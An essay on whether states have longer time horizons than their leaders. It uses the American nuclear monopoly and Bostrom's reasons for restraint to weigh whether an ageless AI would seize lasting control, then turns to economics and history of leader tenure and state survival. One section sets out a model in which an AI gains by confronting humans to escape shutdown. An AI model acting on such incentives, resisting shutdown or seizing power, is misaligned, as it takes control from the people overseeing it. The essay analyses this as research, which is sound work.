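# Do states have longer time horizons than their leaders?

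## The claim that a state looks no further ahead than its leader

An actor's time horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its decisions, and how much weight it gives them. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments postpone costly reforms, or why some rulers keep treaties that others break. Most presidents and prime ministers serve for a few years, and even monarchs who reign for life die, but the states they lead can last for centuries. Whether a state therefore plans further ahead than the people who run it is an old question with no obvious answer. Only people make a state's decisions, and their careers and lives are of ordinary length. But each new leader inherits laws, officials, debts, alliances and unfinished projects, and cannot easily drop them all.

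The question now also comes up in the debate over advanced AI. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought. Some researchers fear that an AI system able to take lasting control of the world would do so, and they look for historical actors who had a comparable chance. The usual example is the United States after 1945, which did not try to take such control while it alone had the bomb. One possible explanation for this restraint is that its leaders were mortal and would soon be out of office, so dominance lasting a thousand years was worth little more to them than dominance lasting ten. An AI that does not age would lack this reason to hold back.

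### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years and six weeks between those tests, only the United States had the weapon, and Harry Truman was president throughout.

Some prominent people wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems for a few years to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly saw no reason to delay an attack. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, instead advised Truman to share the monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the great powers could supervise a global nuclear order together, as Graham Allison recounts in a paper for the Aspen Institute (2024). In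 1946 the United States proposed another form of international control, the Baruch Plan. A United Nations agency would have taken over uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and refused. The United States did not force the issue, and its monopoly ended in 1949.

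How much the United States could have achieved by force is less clear than the example suggests. In an online reading group discussion opened by KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant objected that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If that is right, American restraint needs no special explanation, whether mortality or anything else. The debate over preventive war in those years depends partly on this point.

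### Bostrom's reasons for restraint

The reading group was discussing chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The chapter is the best-known treatment of the American case in writing about AI. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States may have had one, or been in a position to get one, during its nuclear monopoly and for some time after. He then asks why a human organisation with such a lead might decline to use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He gives five kinds of reason and considers whether each would also hold back an AI.

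- **Diminishing returns.** A state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. On average that bet breaks even, but losing everything hurts a state more than a tenfold gain helps it. An AI might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and so take risks that a state would refuse.
- **Decision rules.** People often do not try to maximise anything. They settle for what is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, or act out a social role. Bostrom sees no reason why an artificial agent must do the same.
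- **Uncertainty.** Revolutions that succeed often fail to bring what their instigators promised, and this makes people wary of drastic steps that they cannot undo. A superintelligence might see the likely results more clearly.
- **Internal coordination.** If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty may then do the same to the other twenty-five. Each of the hundred has reason to uphold the existing norms. A single unified agent has no such worry, although Bostrom adds in a note that a group of humans controlling an AI might.
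- **Cost.** Conquest by nuclear war would have been enormously costly even during the monopoly. With a much larger technological lead, the cost could fall close to nothing.

Neither mortality nor discounting is among them. Bostrom comes closest earlier in the chapter, where he says that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would find it easier to pursue long-range clandestine goals. This point is about secrecy and disloyal employees, and it would hold even for an organisation whose members lived for ever.

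The argument from short horizons is an addition to Bostrom's list, and his five reasons do not depend on it. If states are patient, his list still offers plenty of reasons why they hold back and why an AI might not. If leaders' short horizons do restrain states, they are one restraint among several, so their effect is hard to isolate from one case. Other explanations of the American case are mostly close to Bostrom's. One reader in KatjaGrace's group thought that the United States would have refused an even gamble between hegemony and destruction, whereas an AI without risk aversion might have taken it. A participant in the forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guessed that killing millions of people outside self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. KatjaGrace's own remark bears more directly on leaders. She said that even if the United States could have dominated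 the world, any small group of those involved would have found it hard to do so. The people who decide get only a small part of what the state gains, whatever their time horizon.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument from short horizons runs as follows.

1. Leaders of states die or leave office.
2. They therefore discount gains that would arrive long afterwards.
3. The state acts on its leaders' horizon.
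4. An AI need not discount distant gains in this way.
5. So one restraint that has kept states from seizing lasting dominance would be missing in an AI.

The conclusion also assumes that the costs of seizing dominance come early and most of the gains come late. If the gains from conquest exceeded the costs within a year, even a leader with a short horizon would have good reason to attempt it. Research in international relations does little to settle whether the assumption holds. Drezner (2021), in *Power and International Relations*, finds that scholars are rarely explicit about the time span their claims cover, and that they disagree about whether using or accumulating power strengthens or weakens a state over time. If power builds on itself, most of the gain lies far in the future and patience matters a great deal. But if it provokes resistance that erodes it, a patient actor may have less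 reason to seize it than an impatient one.

No published source found so far states all of these premises together, so the argument above is a reconstruction, though parts of it have been published. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before acting, because it could be immortal. This is close to premise 4. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith suggests that non-myopic agents (those that care about more than the near future) seem more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, while myopic ones may give it up after using it. He also expects demand for non-myopic systems, because people and institutions will have long-term work for them.

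This section tests premise 3. Premise 1 is plainly true. Premise 2 is a claim about individual psychology and incentives, and it may hold for some leaders and not for others. Premise 3 is a claim about institutions, that a state's laws, permanent officials, long-term contracts and other institutions do not make it look further ahead than whoever is in charge. If premise 3 is false, a state can be patient even when its leaders are not. The comparison with AI then loses much of its force, because the restraint that an AI is supposed to lack was already weak in states.

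### Horizon, discounting and hazard

In economics, a discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in fifty years counts for about 23 today. Part of the rate may be pure time preference, or impatience, which means wanting a benefit sooner even if it is certain to come. Present bias, a related failing, means giving extra weight to the immediate present. Someone with present bias plans to be patient from next year on but is no more patient when next year comes.

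Another part of discounting comes from risk. A hazard rate is the yearly chance that something ends, such as a leader's tenure, a regime or a state. A leader with a constant 10 per cent hazard of losing office has about a 35 per cent chance of still being there in ten years, and about 12 per cent in twenty. Suppose this leader is not impatient. If the leader cares only about benefits enjoyed in office, a benefit due in twenty years is worth about 12 per cent of its face value. If the leader cares just as much about results after leaving, the benefit keeps its full value. Legacy weight measures this concern for what happens after leaving, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as for results in office). Premise 2 holds only for leaders whose legacy weight is below 1, or who are impatient for other reasons.

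A "short time horizon" can mean several different things. *Shifting Horizons* (Dvir 2021), a study of decisions in international conflict, takes the usual definition from the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport (2012): the weights that decision-makers give to present and future outcomes, and how much they will sacrifice now for gain later. Decision-makers may be unwilling to sacrifice now because they discount the future steeply, because they care little about the outcome, or because they aren't looking that far ahead. If a government declines to pay for a harbour that will take thirty years to build, the refusal alone doesn't show whether it discounts heavily, doesn't much want a harbour, or has never considered anything beyond the next ten years.

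Truman may have held back because he discounted the distant benefits of dominance, but it is equally possible that he did not want dominance enough to do what it required, or that he never considered the very long run. Only the first and third explanations concern time horizons. If the second is right, his age and term of office do not explain his restraint, and the strength of an AI's desire for dominance would matter, however long it expected to run.

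Dvir also gives a reason to doubt that tenure alone sets a leader's horizon. In a survey experiment and in data on leaders in international conflicts from 1918 to 2015, he finds that a decision-maker's situation and personal disposition interact to lengthen or shorten the horizon. A leader with the same number of years left in office may therefore look far ahead in one crisis and only a few weeks ahead in the next.

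### What patience does to an AI's incentives

An AI does not age, but it can still have a hazard rate because people can switch it off, which complicates premise 4. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that earns a reward *r* at every step while it runs, and that humans shut down with probability *p* at each step. The AI can also confront them at a cost *C*, and if it succeeds, nobody can turn it off again.

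In the simplest case, confrontation always works, the reward stays the same afterwards, and the AI multiplies the value of each later step by a factor γ, which is closer to 1 the more patient the AI is. Remaining under human control is then worth *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), and breaking free is worth *r*/(1 − γ) − *C*. If *p* is 5 per cent and γ is 0.99, these values are about 17*r* and 100*r* − *C*, so the AI gains from confrontation unless the cost *C* exceeds about 83*r*. If γ is 0.9, a cost of little more than 3*r* is enough to deter it. A more patient AI therefore does have more to gain from confrontation, which is a premise of the argument from short horizons.

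The risk of shutdown also gives the AI a motive to seize power, because seizing power would remove that risk. If the risk, *p*, is zero, the two options are worth the same before the cost, *C*, is subtracted, and the AI has nothing to gain. A leader, by contrast, cannot escape death by conquering a neighbour, though leaders who could use a conquest to stay in office are closer to the AI's position. In the model, a large enough *C* also represents an aligned AI, whose own values rule out the attempt however patient it is.

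An AI need not be patient either. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for an AI to seek power. The AI has to care about consequences far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the power to be useful afterwards. How existing systems weigh sooner against later outcomes is an empirical question, and their preferences need not match those of an ideal immortal planner.

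The economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that patience makes a dominant AI safer. He applies Mancur Olson's account of predatory rulers, in which a ruler who expects to stay takes only part of what his subjects produce, because taking everything would leave less to take later. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that nobody can punish or escape behaves the same way if it is patient enough, and the worst outcome for humanity occurs only if it is short-sighted. This does not contradict the argument from short horizons, because his result concerns how an actor uses power it already has. Patience could well make an actor both keener to acquire power and gentler in exploiting it.

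### Three meanings of a long horizon

People who say that a state has a long horizon may mean that its aims persist. If a kingdom's rulers all wanted the same port for two hundred years, its policy would look far-sighted. Yet each king might have tried to take the port within his own reign and refused any expense that would benefit only his grandson. Such a kingdom would have avoided goal drift, the change over time in what an institution is trying to achieve, but its policy would not have been patient.

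People who say that a state looks further ahead than its leader may mean that it pays now for distant returns, as when a government plants oaks for ships that its navy will need in a century. The ministers who pay for the oaks may be as impatient as anyone. Perhaps a law forbids them to spend the money on anything else, and they would lose more than they gained by repealing it. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device, because it makes a plan harder for one's later self or successors to abandon.

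The last possibility is that the people now in charge give little weight to their own tenure. Dvir opens with an example of this. George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 not to raise taxes, then accepted an increase in the 1990 budget negotiations, knowing it would hurt him politically. He lost the 1992 election, and the economy grew strongly under his successor. Even if Bush was as public-spirited as this reading suggests, the patience was his own, and the state had it only while he was in office.

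For premise 3, the most important meaning of a long time horizon is paying now for distant returns. Institutional patience is a state's capacity to act for distant results even though the people who decide keep changing, and premise 3 in effect denies that states have any. Evidence against premise 3 would be a state that keeps spending money on gains due long after its leaders have gone, under leaders who would rather have spent it on themselves. Persistent aims do not refute the premise, because a succession of impatient leaders can share an aim. Selfless leaders do not refute it either, because they are exceptions to premise 2, and a state that follows them is still acting on its leaders' horizon.

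## How time in office, and the lifespan of states, turn into discount rates

Premise 2 of the argument from short horizons holds that leaders discount whatever happens long after they are gone. Olson (1993) made a version of this claim about property rather than conquest in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. He argued that whether an unrestrained ruler leaves his subjects' wealth alone depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Thompson's model of a patient superintelligence applies the same reasoning.

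### Olson's argument

Olson starts with a bandit chief who settles in one territory and takes his loot as regular taxes, which gives him a stake in how much the territory produces. If taxes bring him a third of national income, he also gets a third of any increase. He therefore gains by spending on public goods such as order and roads until the last unit he spends adds only three units to national income. His subjects would want him to spend more, while a raider passing through would spend nothing.

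A ruler who expects a long reign also has a reason to protect property. Large investments pay most of their return late, and people won't make them if they fear that he will seize their assets. Without those investments, he would collect less tax over his reign.

Suppose a ruler expects to last only one more year. By Olson's rule, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in his remaining time. If a mill is worth 100 and earns 10 a year, of which he takes a third in tax, a year of taxes brings him about 3, while seizing the mill brings him 100. Ten years of taxes would still bring only 33, so on this comparison alone he would have to expect thirty years in power before he left the mill to its owner. A ruler with ten years ahead of him is restrained because other owners would stop building mills, and he would still be in power to collect the smaller revenue. A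 ruler with one year left will be gone before that happens. For the same reason, he gains by defaulting on his debts, no longer enforcing long-term contracts and printing money, since the inflation comes later.

The damage also reaches reigns that turn out to be long. A ruler can promise never to confiscate anything, but an absolute ruler can by definition overrule any judge who tries to hold him to it. His subjects must also allow for a coup or his death without an heir, so they invest less whatever he intends. War has a similar effect. Olson remarks that when borders are uncertain, a ruler's horizon over a particular province shortens even if he is confident of ruling somewhere. The relevant hazard is the chance of losing the asset, whether through death or in some other way. Olson thinks that subjects therefore had good reason to wish the king a long life, and to put up with hereditary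 succession if it made him care about his heir's revenue.

Olson's comparison with democracies implies that premise 3, the claim that a state acts on its leaders' horizon, holds where nobody can overrule the leader but much less well where courts can. He concedes that elected leaders may look even less far ahead than autocrats, and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency because of it. Yet people in secure democracies sign very long contracts, set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and endow foundations that they expect to last indefinitely, because they expect the courts to enforce their rights under whichever government is in office.

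Olson relies mostly on broad historical generalisations, such as his claim that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has ever consistently respected property and contracts. The closest he comes to citing a test is a study by J. Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer, which found that cities in medieval and early modern Europe grew much faster under less autocratic governments. That study compares kinds of regime, and differences in rulers' horizons are only one possible reason for the faster growth.

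### What one project is worth to a leader and to a state

The same arithmetic applies to building as to seizing. Suppose a project costs 1 today and pays 0.05 a year for ever, starting a year from now. Pure time preference is 1 per cent a year. Each year, the leader has a 15 per cent chance of leaving office and the state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ceasing to exist.

A leader who cares only about years in office has a 0.85 chance of still being there for the first payment, and impatience divides that payment by 1.01. Each further year multiplies the value by the same factor, about 0.84. The whole stream is then worth 0.05 × 0.85/(0.01 + 0.15), or about 0.27, so the leader refuses to pay 1 for it. For the state, the stream is worth 0.05 × 0.995/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 3.32, so the project is well worth its cost. The leader is discounting at nearly 19 per cent a year and the state at 1.5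 per cent.

A large enough legacy weight closes this gap. Payments after the leader's exit are worth 3.32 − 0.27, or about 3.05. A leader with legacy weight *L* values the project at 0.27 + 3.05*L*, which exceeds the cost of 1 when *L* is above about 0.24. A leader who cares a quarter as much about the country's fortunes after leaving office as before will therefore build.

The length of a leader's tenure matters less than one might expect. If the exit hazard doubles to 30 per cent, the weight a leader must place on what happens after leaving office to justify building rises only from 0.24 to 0.28. Even a leader certain to be gone before the first payment arrives would build with a weight above 0.30. A leader who cares nothing for what comes afterwards, however, would build only if the exit hazard were below about 3.8 per cent, an expected stay of some twenty-six years. The prospect of leaving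 office therefore shortens a state's horizon only to the extent that its leader doesn't care what happens afterwards.

This result depends on how good the project is. If it yielded only 0.02 a year, it would still be worth about 1.33 to the state, but the leader would need a legacy weight of about 0.73 to build it. Moderately public-spirited leaders would therefore build a very good harbour but not a merely adequate one. Conquest for benefits a thousand years away would also require a high legacy weight if it had large early costs.

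The figure of 3.32 is the value to an imaginary person who lives as long as the state and collects every payment, which no cabinet member does. Unless institutions constrain the leader, the state's longer life matters only through the leader's legacy weight.

### Turnover without death

A state can also act impatiently even if nobody dies or retires. Suppose there are two permanent parties, one that wants to spend public money on defence and one that wants to spend it on schools. In each later year, the party now in office has a chance *q* of being in power, whoever governed the year before. It values a unit of money at 1 if it does the spending and at *w*, which is less than 1, if the other party does.

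Money available this year is worth 1 to the governing party, because the party can spend the money as it likes. Money available in any later year is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*w*, before ordinary discounting. If *q* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.4, this comes to 0.7. The same factor applies to every later year, a pattern called present bias.

Suppose that a unit saved for a year grows to 1.2, that the party in office values spending in any later year at 0.7 times spending now, and that there is no ordinary discounting. The party spends now, because a unit spent is worth 1 and a unit saved is worth 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84. But it would like next year's government to save for the year after, because the factor of 0.7 applies equally to both years and saving yields 20 per cent more. When next year comes, whoever governs faces the original choice and spends. Both parties could gain from a rule that binds whichever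 of them is in power, which is the usual argument for savings funds that later governments cannot easily raid.

In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini model two parties that disagree about what the government should buy. The party in office borrows more than it would if it were sure of staying, because a rival that takes over will have to repay part of the debt with money it would have spent on its own priorities. In the model, debt rises as the parties' preferences move further apart and as the incumbent's chance of re-election falls. Mark Aguiar and Manuel Amador applied the idea to economic growth in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (2011). In their model, governments prefer spending that happens while they are in power, and they cannot commit to repaying foreign debt or leaving investors' capital alone. The stronger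 the preference for immediate spending, the more slowly the economy approaches its long-run level of income.

In these models, *w* works like legacy weight for a single leader, except that a party that loses office expects to return, while a leader who leaves usually does not. If the project described above pays its 0.05 a year into the treasury, it is worth 0.7 × 3.32, or about 2.32, to the governing party, so the party builds it. Even a party that put no value on its rival's spending would value the project at about 1.66. Alternation in office encourages governments to borrow and to spend any surplus, but it does not by itself make them reject a lasting project with a good return.

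The constant chance *q* is a simplification. Incumbents usually have an advantage, so a party that governs now is more likely to govern next year than in ten years. Suppose the party in power has a 0.85 chance of keeping it each year, and the party out of power has a 0.15 chance of regaining it. With *w* still at 0.4, the factor is about 0.91 for next year, 0.85 for the year after and 0.80 for the third, then falls gradually towards 0.7. The bias is then spread over several years instead of falling entirely between this year and the next.

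### How long leaders last

The 15 per cent in the worked example is an assumption, and actual exit rates are higher. The main source for these rates is Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a version covering 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. The dataset lists the person who actually held power in each independent state. This is normally the prime minister in parliamentary systems, the president in presidential and mixed systems, and the party chairman in communist states. Rafael Trujillo, however, counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, although somebody else was president.

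The data contain 3,025 spells in office with a mean length of 1,523 days, a little over four years, which corresponds to an exit rate of about 24 per cent a year. According to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page, version 4.1 extends the record to the end of 2015. RDocumentation lists 3,409 spells for that version, and *archigossums*, a yearly summary of the same data, has 14,707 state-years, so the rate is still about 23 per cent.

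An average discount rate describes few leaders, because their time in office varies so much. If every leader faced a constant annual hazard of 24 per cent, half would be gone within about three years. Instead, half are gone within two, the shortest-serving 5 per cent last less than three weeks, and the longest-serving 5 per cent stay for more than sixteen years. Some leaders can reasonably plan for decades, but many cannot plan even for the next budget.

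At 24 per cent, a leader who cares only about time in office values the project at 0.15. Death contributes little to that rate. Of the 3,025 spells, 184, or about 6 per cent, ended through natural causes, 1,955 ended in a regular way, through elections, term limits or voluntary retirement, and 577 ended in irregular removal, mostly by force. Goemans and colleagues tabulate 11,896 country-years, so natural deaths come to about 1.5 per cent a year. A leader who faced only that risk would value the project at nearly 2, and would build it even without caring about legacy.

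The comparison somewhat understates the risk of death, because leaders who could leave only by dying would grow old in office and their risk would rise. Even so, leaders' horizons are short mainly because of politics. For most leaders, the next election or the army's loyalty is a more pressing limit than death, although arguments about short horizons usually emphasize mortality.

### How long regimes, constitutions and states last

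A project can outlive the leader who starts it, but it may still depend on the survival of the regime that supports it, the constitution that protects it or the state that owns it, each of which has its own hazard rate.

Tables compiled by Goemans and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often regimes change. They count a year as one of irregular regime change if a leader lost power irregularly and a new leader came in irregularly within twelve months. This excludes cases where a coup removes a president but the vice-president takes over as the constitution provides. They found 245 such years among 11,896 country-years, or 2.1 per cent. Using the Polity data, which score how democratic countries are, they found 190 years in which a country crossed the threshold of democracy in either direction, or 1.6 per cent. Only fifteen years appear on both lists, so some kind of regime change occurred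 in about 3.5 per cent of country-years.

The standard work on written constitutions is *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. They applied survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to national constitutions from 1789 onwards. They estimate that half of all constitutions are gone within about nineteen years. If the risk of a constitution ending were constant, it would be about 3.6 per cent a year.

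States last much longer. Tanisha Fazal (2007), in *State Death*, treats a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count, 66 of 207 states died between 1816 and 2000, around fifty of them violently. If some seventy states existed in an average year, that is 66 deaths in about 13,000 state-years, or an annual hazard of about 0.5 per cent, the figure used in the worked example. But violent state death became rare after 1945, so a nineteenth-century government had more reason than a present-day one to fear that a neighbour would take the returns on its investments.

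Two studies of older polities differ on whether that hazard stays constant. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. That implies a hazard of about 0.45 per cent a year, the same for young and old empires. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

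The disagreement matters for discounting because only a constant hazard gives a constant discount rate. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, no single yearly rate fits premodern states, and an old state should discount distant benefits more heavily than a new one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk levels off at 0.9 per cent. The project is then worth about 2.6 to an old state, which is less than 3.3 but still far more than it costs. Even a large error in states' hazard would not change the decision.

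The table shows what the project would be worth if its payments lasted only as long as each of these, with pure time preference still at 1 per cent.

| What ends | Data | Yearly hazard | Worth of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's time in office | Goemans and colleagues, 1875–2004 | 24% | 0.15 |
| A constitution | Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, since 1789 | 3.6% | 1.05 |
| A regime, by either measure | Goemans and colleagues, 1875–2004 | 3.5% | 1.07 |
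| A regime, irregular change only | Goemans and colleagues, 1875–2004 | 2.1% | 1.58 |
| A state | Fazal, 1816–2000 | 0.5% | 3.32 |
| An ancient empire | Arbesman | 0.45% | 3.43 |

States are long-lived, but the constitutions that bind their governments often are not, and this difference is the important one for institutional patience. A harbour keeps working under a new constitution, and usually under a foreign conqueror too, so the 0.5 per cent rate may be too high if one cares about the inhabitants rather than which state governs them. But a savings fund protected only by a constitutional clause may last no longer than the clause. The project barely pays for itself if it faces the hazard for constitutions, and the leader in the worked example, who has a 15 per cent exit hazard, would then need a legacy weight of about 0.94 to build it, instead of 0.24. A leader who expects successors to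 undo the project has little reason to pay for it, however much the leader cares about posterity.

### Patient rulers who prefer a poor country

In Olson's theory, a ruler with a longer horizon invests more, so a secure ruler is better for his subjects. The same holds in the worked example because the project does not affect how long the leader stays. If development itself threatens the ruler, a longer horizon can instead reduce investment.

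Suppose, in the same example, that holding office is worth *R* a year to the ruler, and that building the project raises his yearly chance of losing office by one percentage point, perhaps because a new road lets opponents gather in the capital. For an insecure ruler, whose chance of losing office rises from 15 to 16 per cent, the expected value of office falls by about 0.37*R*. For a secure ruler, whose chance rises from 2 to 3 per cent, it falls by about 8.4*R*, more than twenty times as much. The secure ruler would otherwise have built the project, which is still worth about 1.21 to him at the higher risk. He now refuses it if *R* is more than about 0.025, half of the project's yearly return.

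*When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) sets out a general model in which an elite receives a fixed share of national income and decides how much to spend on infrastructure, which raises output but also makes it easier for the excluded group to take power. If the elite's share is modest, the excluded group does not want to replace it, and Olson's result holds. Once the share is large enough to be worth taking, the elite weighs the benefit of more infrastructure against the risk of losing power. The more it values the future, the more it fears that risk and the less it builds. Robinson then lets infrastructure last from one period to the next, which also gives a patient elite a reason to build more. He treats the relative strength of the two effects as an empirical question.

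His evidence comes from particular dictatorships. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua from 1937 to 1979 and owned perhaps a third of the economy, so on Olson's theory it had both the stake and the time to develop the country. Income per head grew by 0.8 per cent a year in that period, the slowest rate in Latin America. Under the Duvaliers, Haiti's road network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 ten years later. In Zaire, President Mobutu, who thought roads would help anyone organising against him, let a network of some 90,000 miles shrink to about 6,000. The Russian and Habsburg emperors had similar worries about railways. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track and Austria-Hungary 1,357, against 9,797 in Britain.

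Robinson recognises that a dynasty may rule for forty years without having expected to. Each Somoza may have thought he would fall within the year and been lucky, in which case his behaviour fits Olson's argument. Robinson answers that historians describe both the Somozas and the Duvaliers as secure for long stretches, and that the Somozas faced serious danger only in 1944, 1947 and 1954. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on using the historical record to infer what dictators expected. Robinson also chose his cases and did not test the claim on a larger sample.

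*A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024) focuses on the time horizon itself. In its model, a dictator divides tax revenue each period between his own consumption and infrastructure. Infrastructure creates skilled jobs, and parents educate their children to compete for them. Educated children are more likely to acquire democratic values, which make them more willing to protest, and the regime is more likely to fall as more citizens hold these values. In a poor country few people are educated, so the dictator invests heavily to raise future revenue. As a middle class grows he invests less, and in the main case the economy settles at an intermediate level where investment only replaces infrastructure that wears out.

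Park then varies how many periods ahead the dictator looks. From two periods on, each added period lowers the level at which the economy settles, because a dictator who looks further ahead has more years of rule to protect and gives up growth to protect them. A dictator who looks only one period ahead, however, ignores the revenue that infrastructure will produce after that, and he may let the economy decay where a slightly more patient one would build it up. Olson's one-year ruler is therefore still a danger in Park's model, but from two periods on a longer horizon has the opposite effect to the one Olson described.

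The reversal depends on the threat from the middle class. If educated citizens are no readier to protest than others, the intermediate case disappears, and the economy either declines or develops fully. Park illustrates the model with examples but does not test it. North Korea stayed poor under a hereditary dictatorship, while South Korea grew quickly under generals whose hold on power was less certain. He also suggests that Xi Jinping's extended rule in China may lengthen the leadership's horizon and slow development. The two Koreas differ in too many other ways to settle the question, and the prediction about China is still open.

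Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* raises a related doubt about Olson, that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power and not revenue. That motive is easy to understand given what happens to fallen rulers. Among leaders whom domestic opponents removed irregularly, Goemans and colleagues find that 43 per cent went into exile, 18 per cent to prison and 20 per cent to their deaths within a year. Of those who left in a regular way, 93 per cent suffered no punishment. A ruler who faces irregular removal cares a great deal about what happens after he leaves office, but his concern for his own fate gives him no reason to make long-term investments that would benefit his successors.

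A government that neglects its roads may be run by someone who expects to be gone next year, or by someone who intends to rule for thirty years and is willing to sacrifice the country's growth to do so. Either leader can leave a state that fails to provide for the distant future, but a longer term of office would help only in the first case.

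## How offices and dynasties survive a ruler's death

The harbour in the worked example keeps producing benefits after its builder leaves office only if a successor keeps it and honours the contracts behind it. If each new ruler could cancel the last one's commitments, few people would lend to a government, or build for one, beyond the current reign. Most states therefore follow a legal rule that an office and its obligations outlive the holder. Hereditary monarchies also settle in advance who the next holder will be, usually someone the present ruler cares about.

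### The king who never dies

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that states need a way to replace their rulers because all rulers are mortal. Without one, people under a king would return to civil war when he died, and people under an assembly would do so once in every generation. Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man and calls the right of succession its "artificial eternity of life". Democracies don't have this problem because the whole people never dies at once, and an aristocratic assembly can elect new members. Succession is harder in a monarchy, where Hobbes insists that the reigning king must decide who follows him, either by will or by leaving an existing custom in place. If there is neither a will nor a custom, his subjects should presume that he wanted the monarchy to continue under one of his own children.

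English lawyers had reached a similar position ninety years earlier in a dispute over leases. Edward VI, who became king at nine, had leased out land before he came of age. The crown's lawyers defended the leases by arguing that a king has two bodies. His natural body can be a child's, and it can fall ill and die. His "body politic" consists of government and has no age, so his acts as king are valid even when he is a child. On this theory a king's death was only a "demise", in which the body politic passed from a dead natural body to a living one. The University of Oregon's *Ernst Kantorowicz and the medieval political concept of the "King's Two Bodies"* reproduces the main passages from Edmund Plowden's law reports. Ernst Kantorowicz's *The King's Two Bodies* (1957) traces the idea back to the Middle Ages.

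The legal historian Frederic Maitland thought the doctrine of the king's two bodies was "metaphysiological nonsense". Shoemaker (2017), in *The King's Two Bodies as Lamentation*, retells his favourite example. In 1715 a baron rebelled and forfeited his land to the crown. His peasants, who owed a payment whenever their lord died, were delighted because their new lord was the king, and the king never dies. Parliament decided that they owed the payment to the king's mortal body. Lawyers and legislators chose which obligations went with the office and which with the person, because the office's immortality did not by itself settle who owed what.

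### Costa Rica and the usurper's contracts

Modern international law applies the same idea to whole governments. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's Secretary of War, overthrew the president. He won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, brought in a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left the country. His government fell the next month. In 1920 the restored Congress passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco.

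Two British-backed companies lost by it. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in notes from the regime. An oil company held a concession to explore half the country and to work any deposits it found for fifty years. The government that granted the concession lasted only about fourteen more months. Britain took up both claims, and the two states agreed to let William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, decide them. The United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923) reproduces his award.

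Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had violated the constitution of 1871, so his acts bound nobody. Taft answered that every revolution violates the constitution it overthrows. His test was whether Tinoco had actually governed, with the people's acquiescence and without a rival, and for about two years he had. Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never recognised his government. Taft gave this little weight, because the United States and its allies had objected to how Tinoco took power, which was weak evidence of whether he held it. A change of government does not change a state's rights and obligations, so Congress could not cancel the contracts merely because a usurper had signed them.

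Taft then asked whether the claims would have been valid against Tinoco himself, and found that neither would. The bank had paid 200,000 dollars to Tinoco and his brother when it knew that the regime was collapsing. Half was for Tinoco's expenses abroad, and half was purportedly four years' advance salary and costs for his brother as minister to Italy. Taft held that the bank could recover only money supplied for legitimate public use, and awarded it only a mortgage that Costa Rica had already obtained from the brother's widow. The oil concession failed because it limited future taxes, which under Tinoco's own constitution required the approval of both chambers of Congress sitting together, and only one chamber had approved it.

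The leading case on the continuity of states thus did not make Costa Rica honour any contract. But Taft noted that after Napoleon's fall, the French kings Louis XVIII and Louis Philippe compensated foreigners, as far as they could, for losses his government had caused.

The rule lets a short-lived government make long-term agreements, since an investor who trusts it can worry less about who will be president in ten years. It also lets a leader who cares nothing for his successors leave them his debts, as the governing party does in Alesina and Tabellini's model. Taft's condition about public use prevents only the crudest cases of this, since a loan spent on a popular subsidy just before an election would meet it.

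### An heir who can afford to wait

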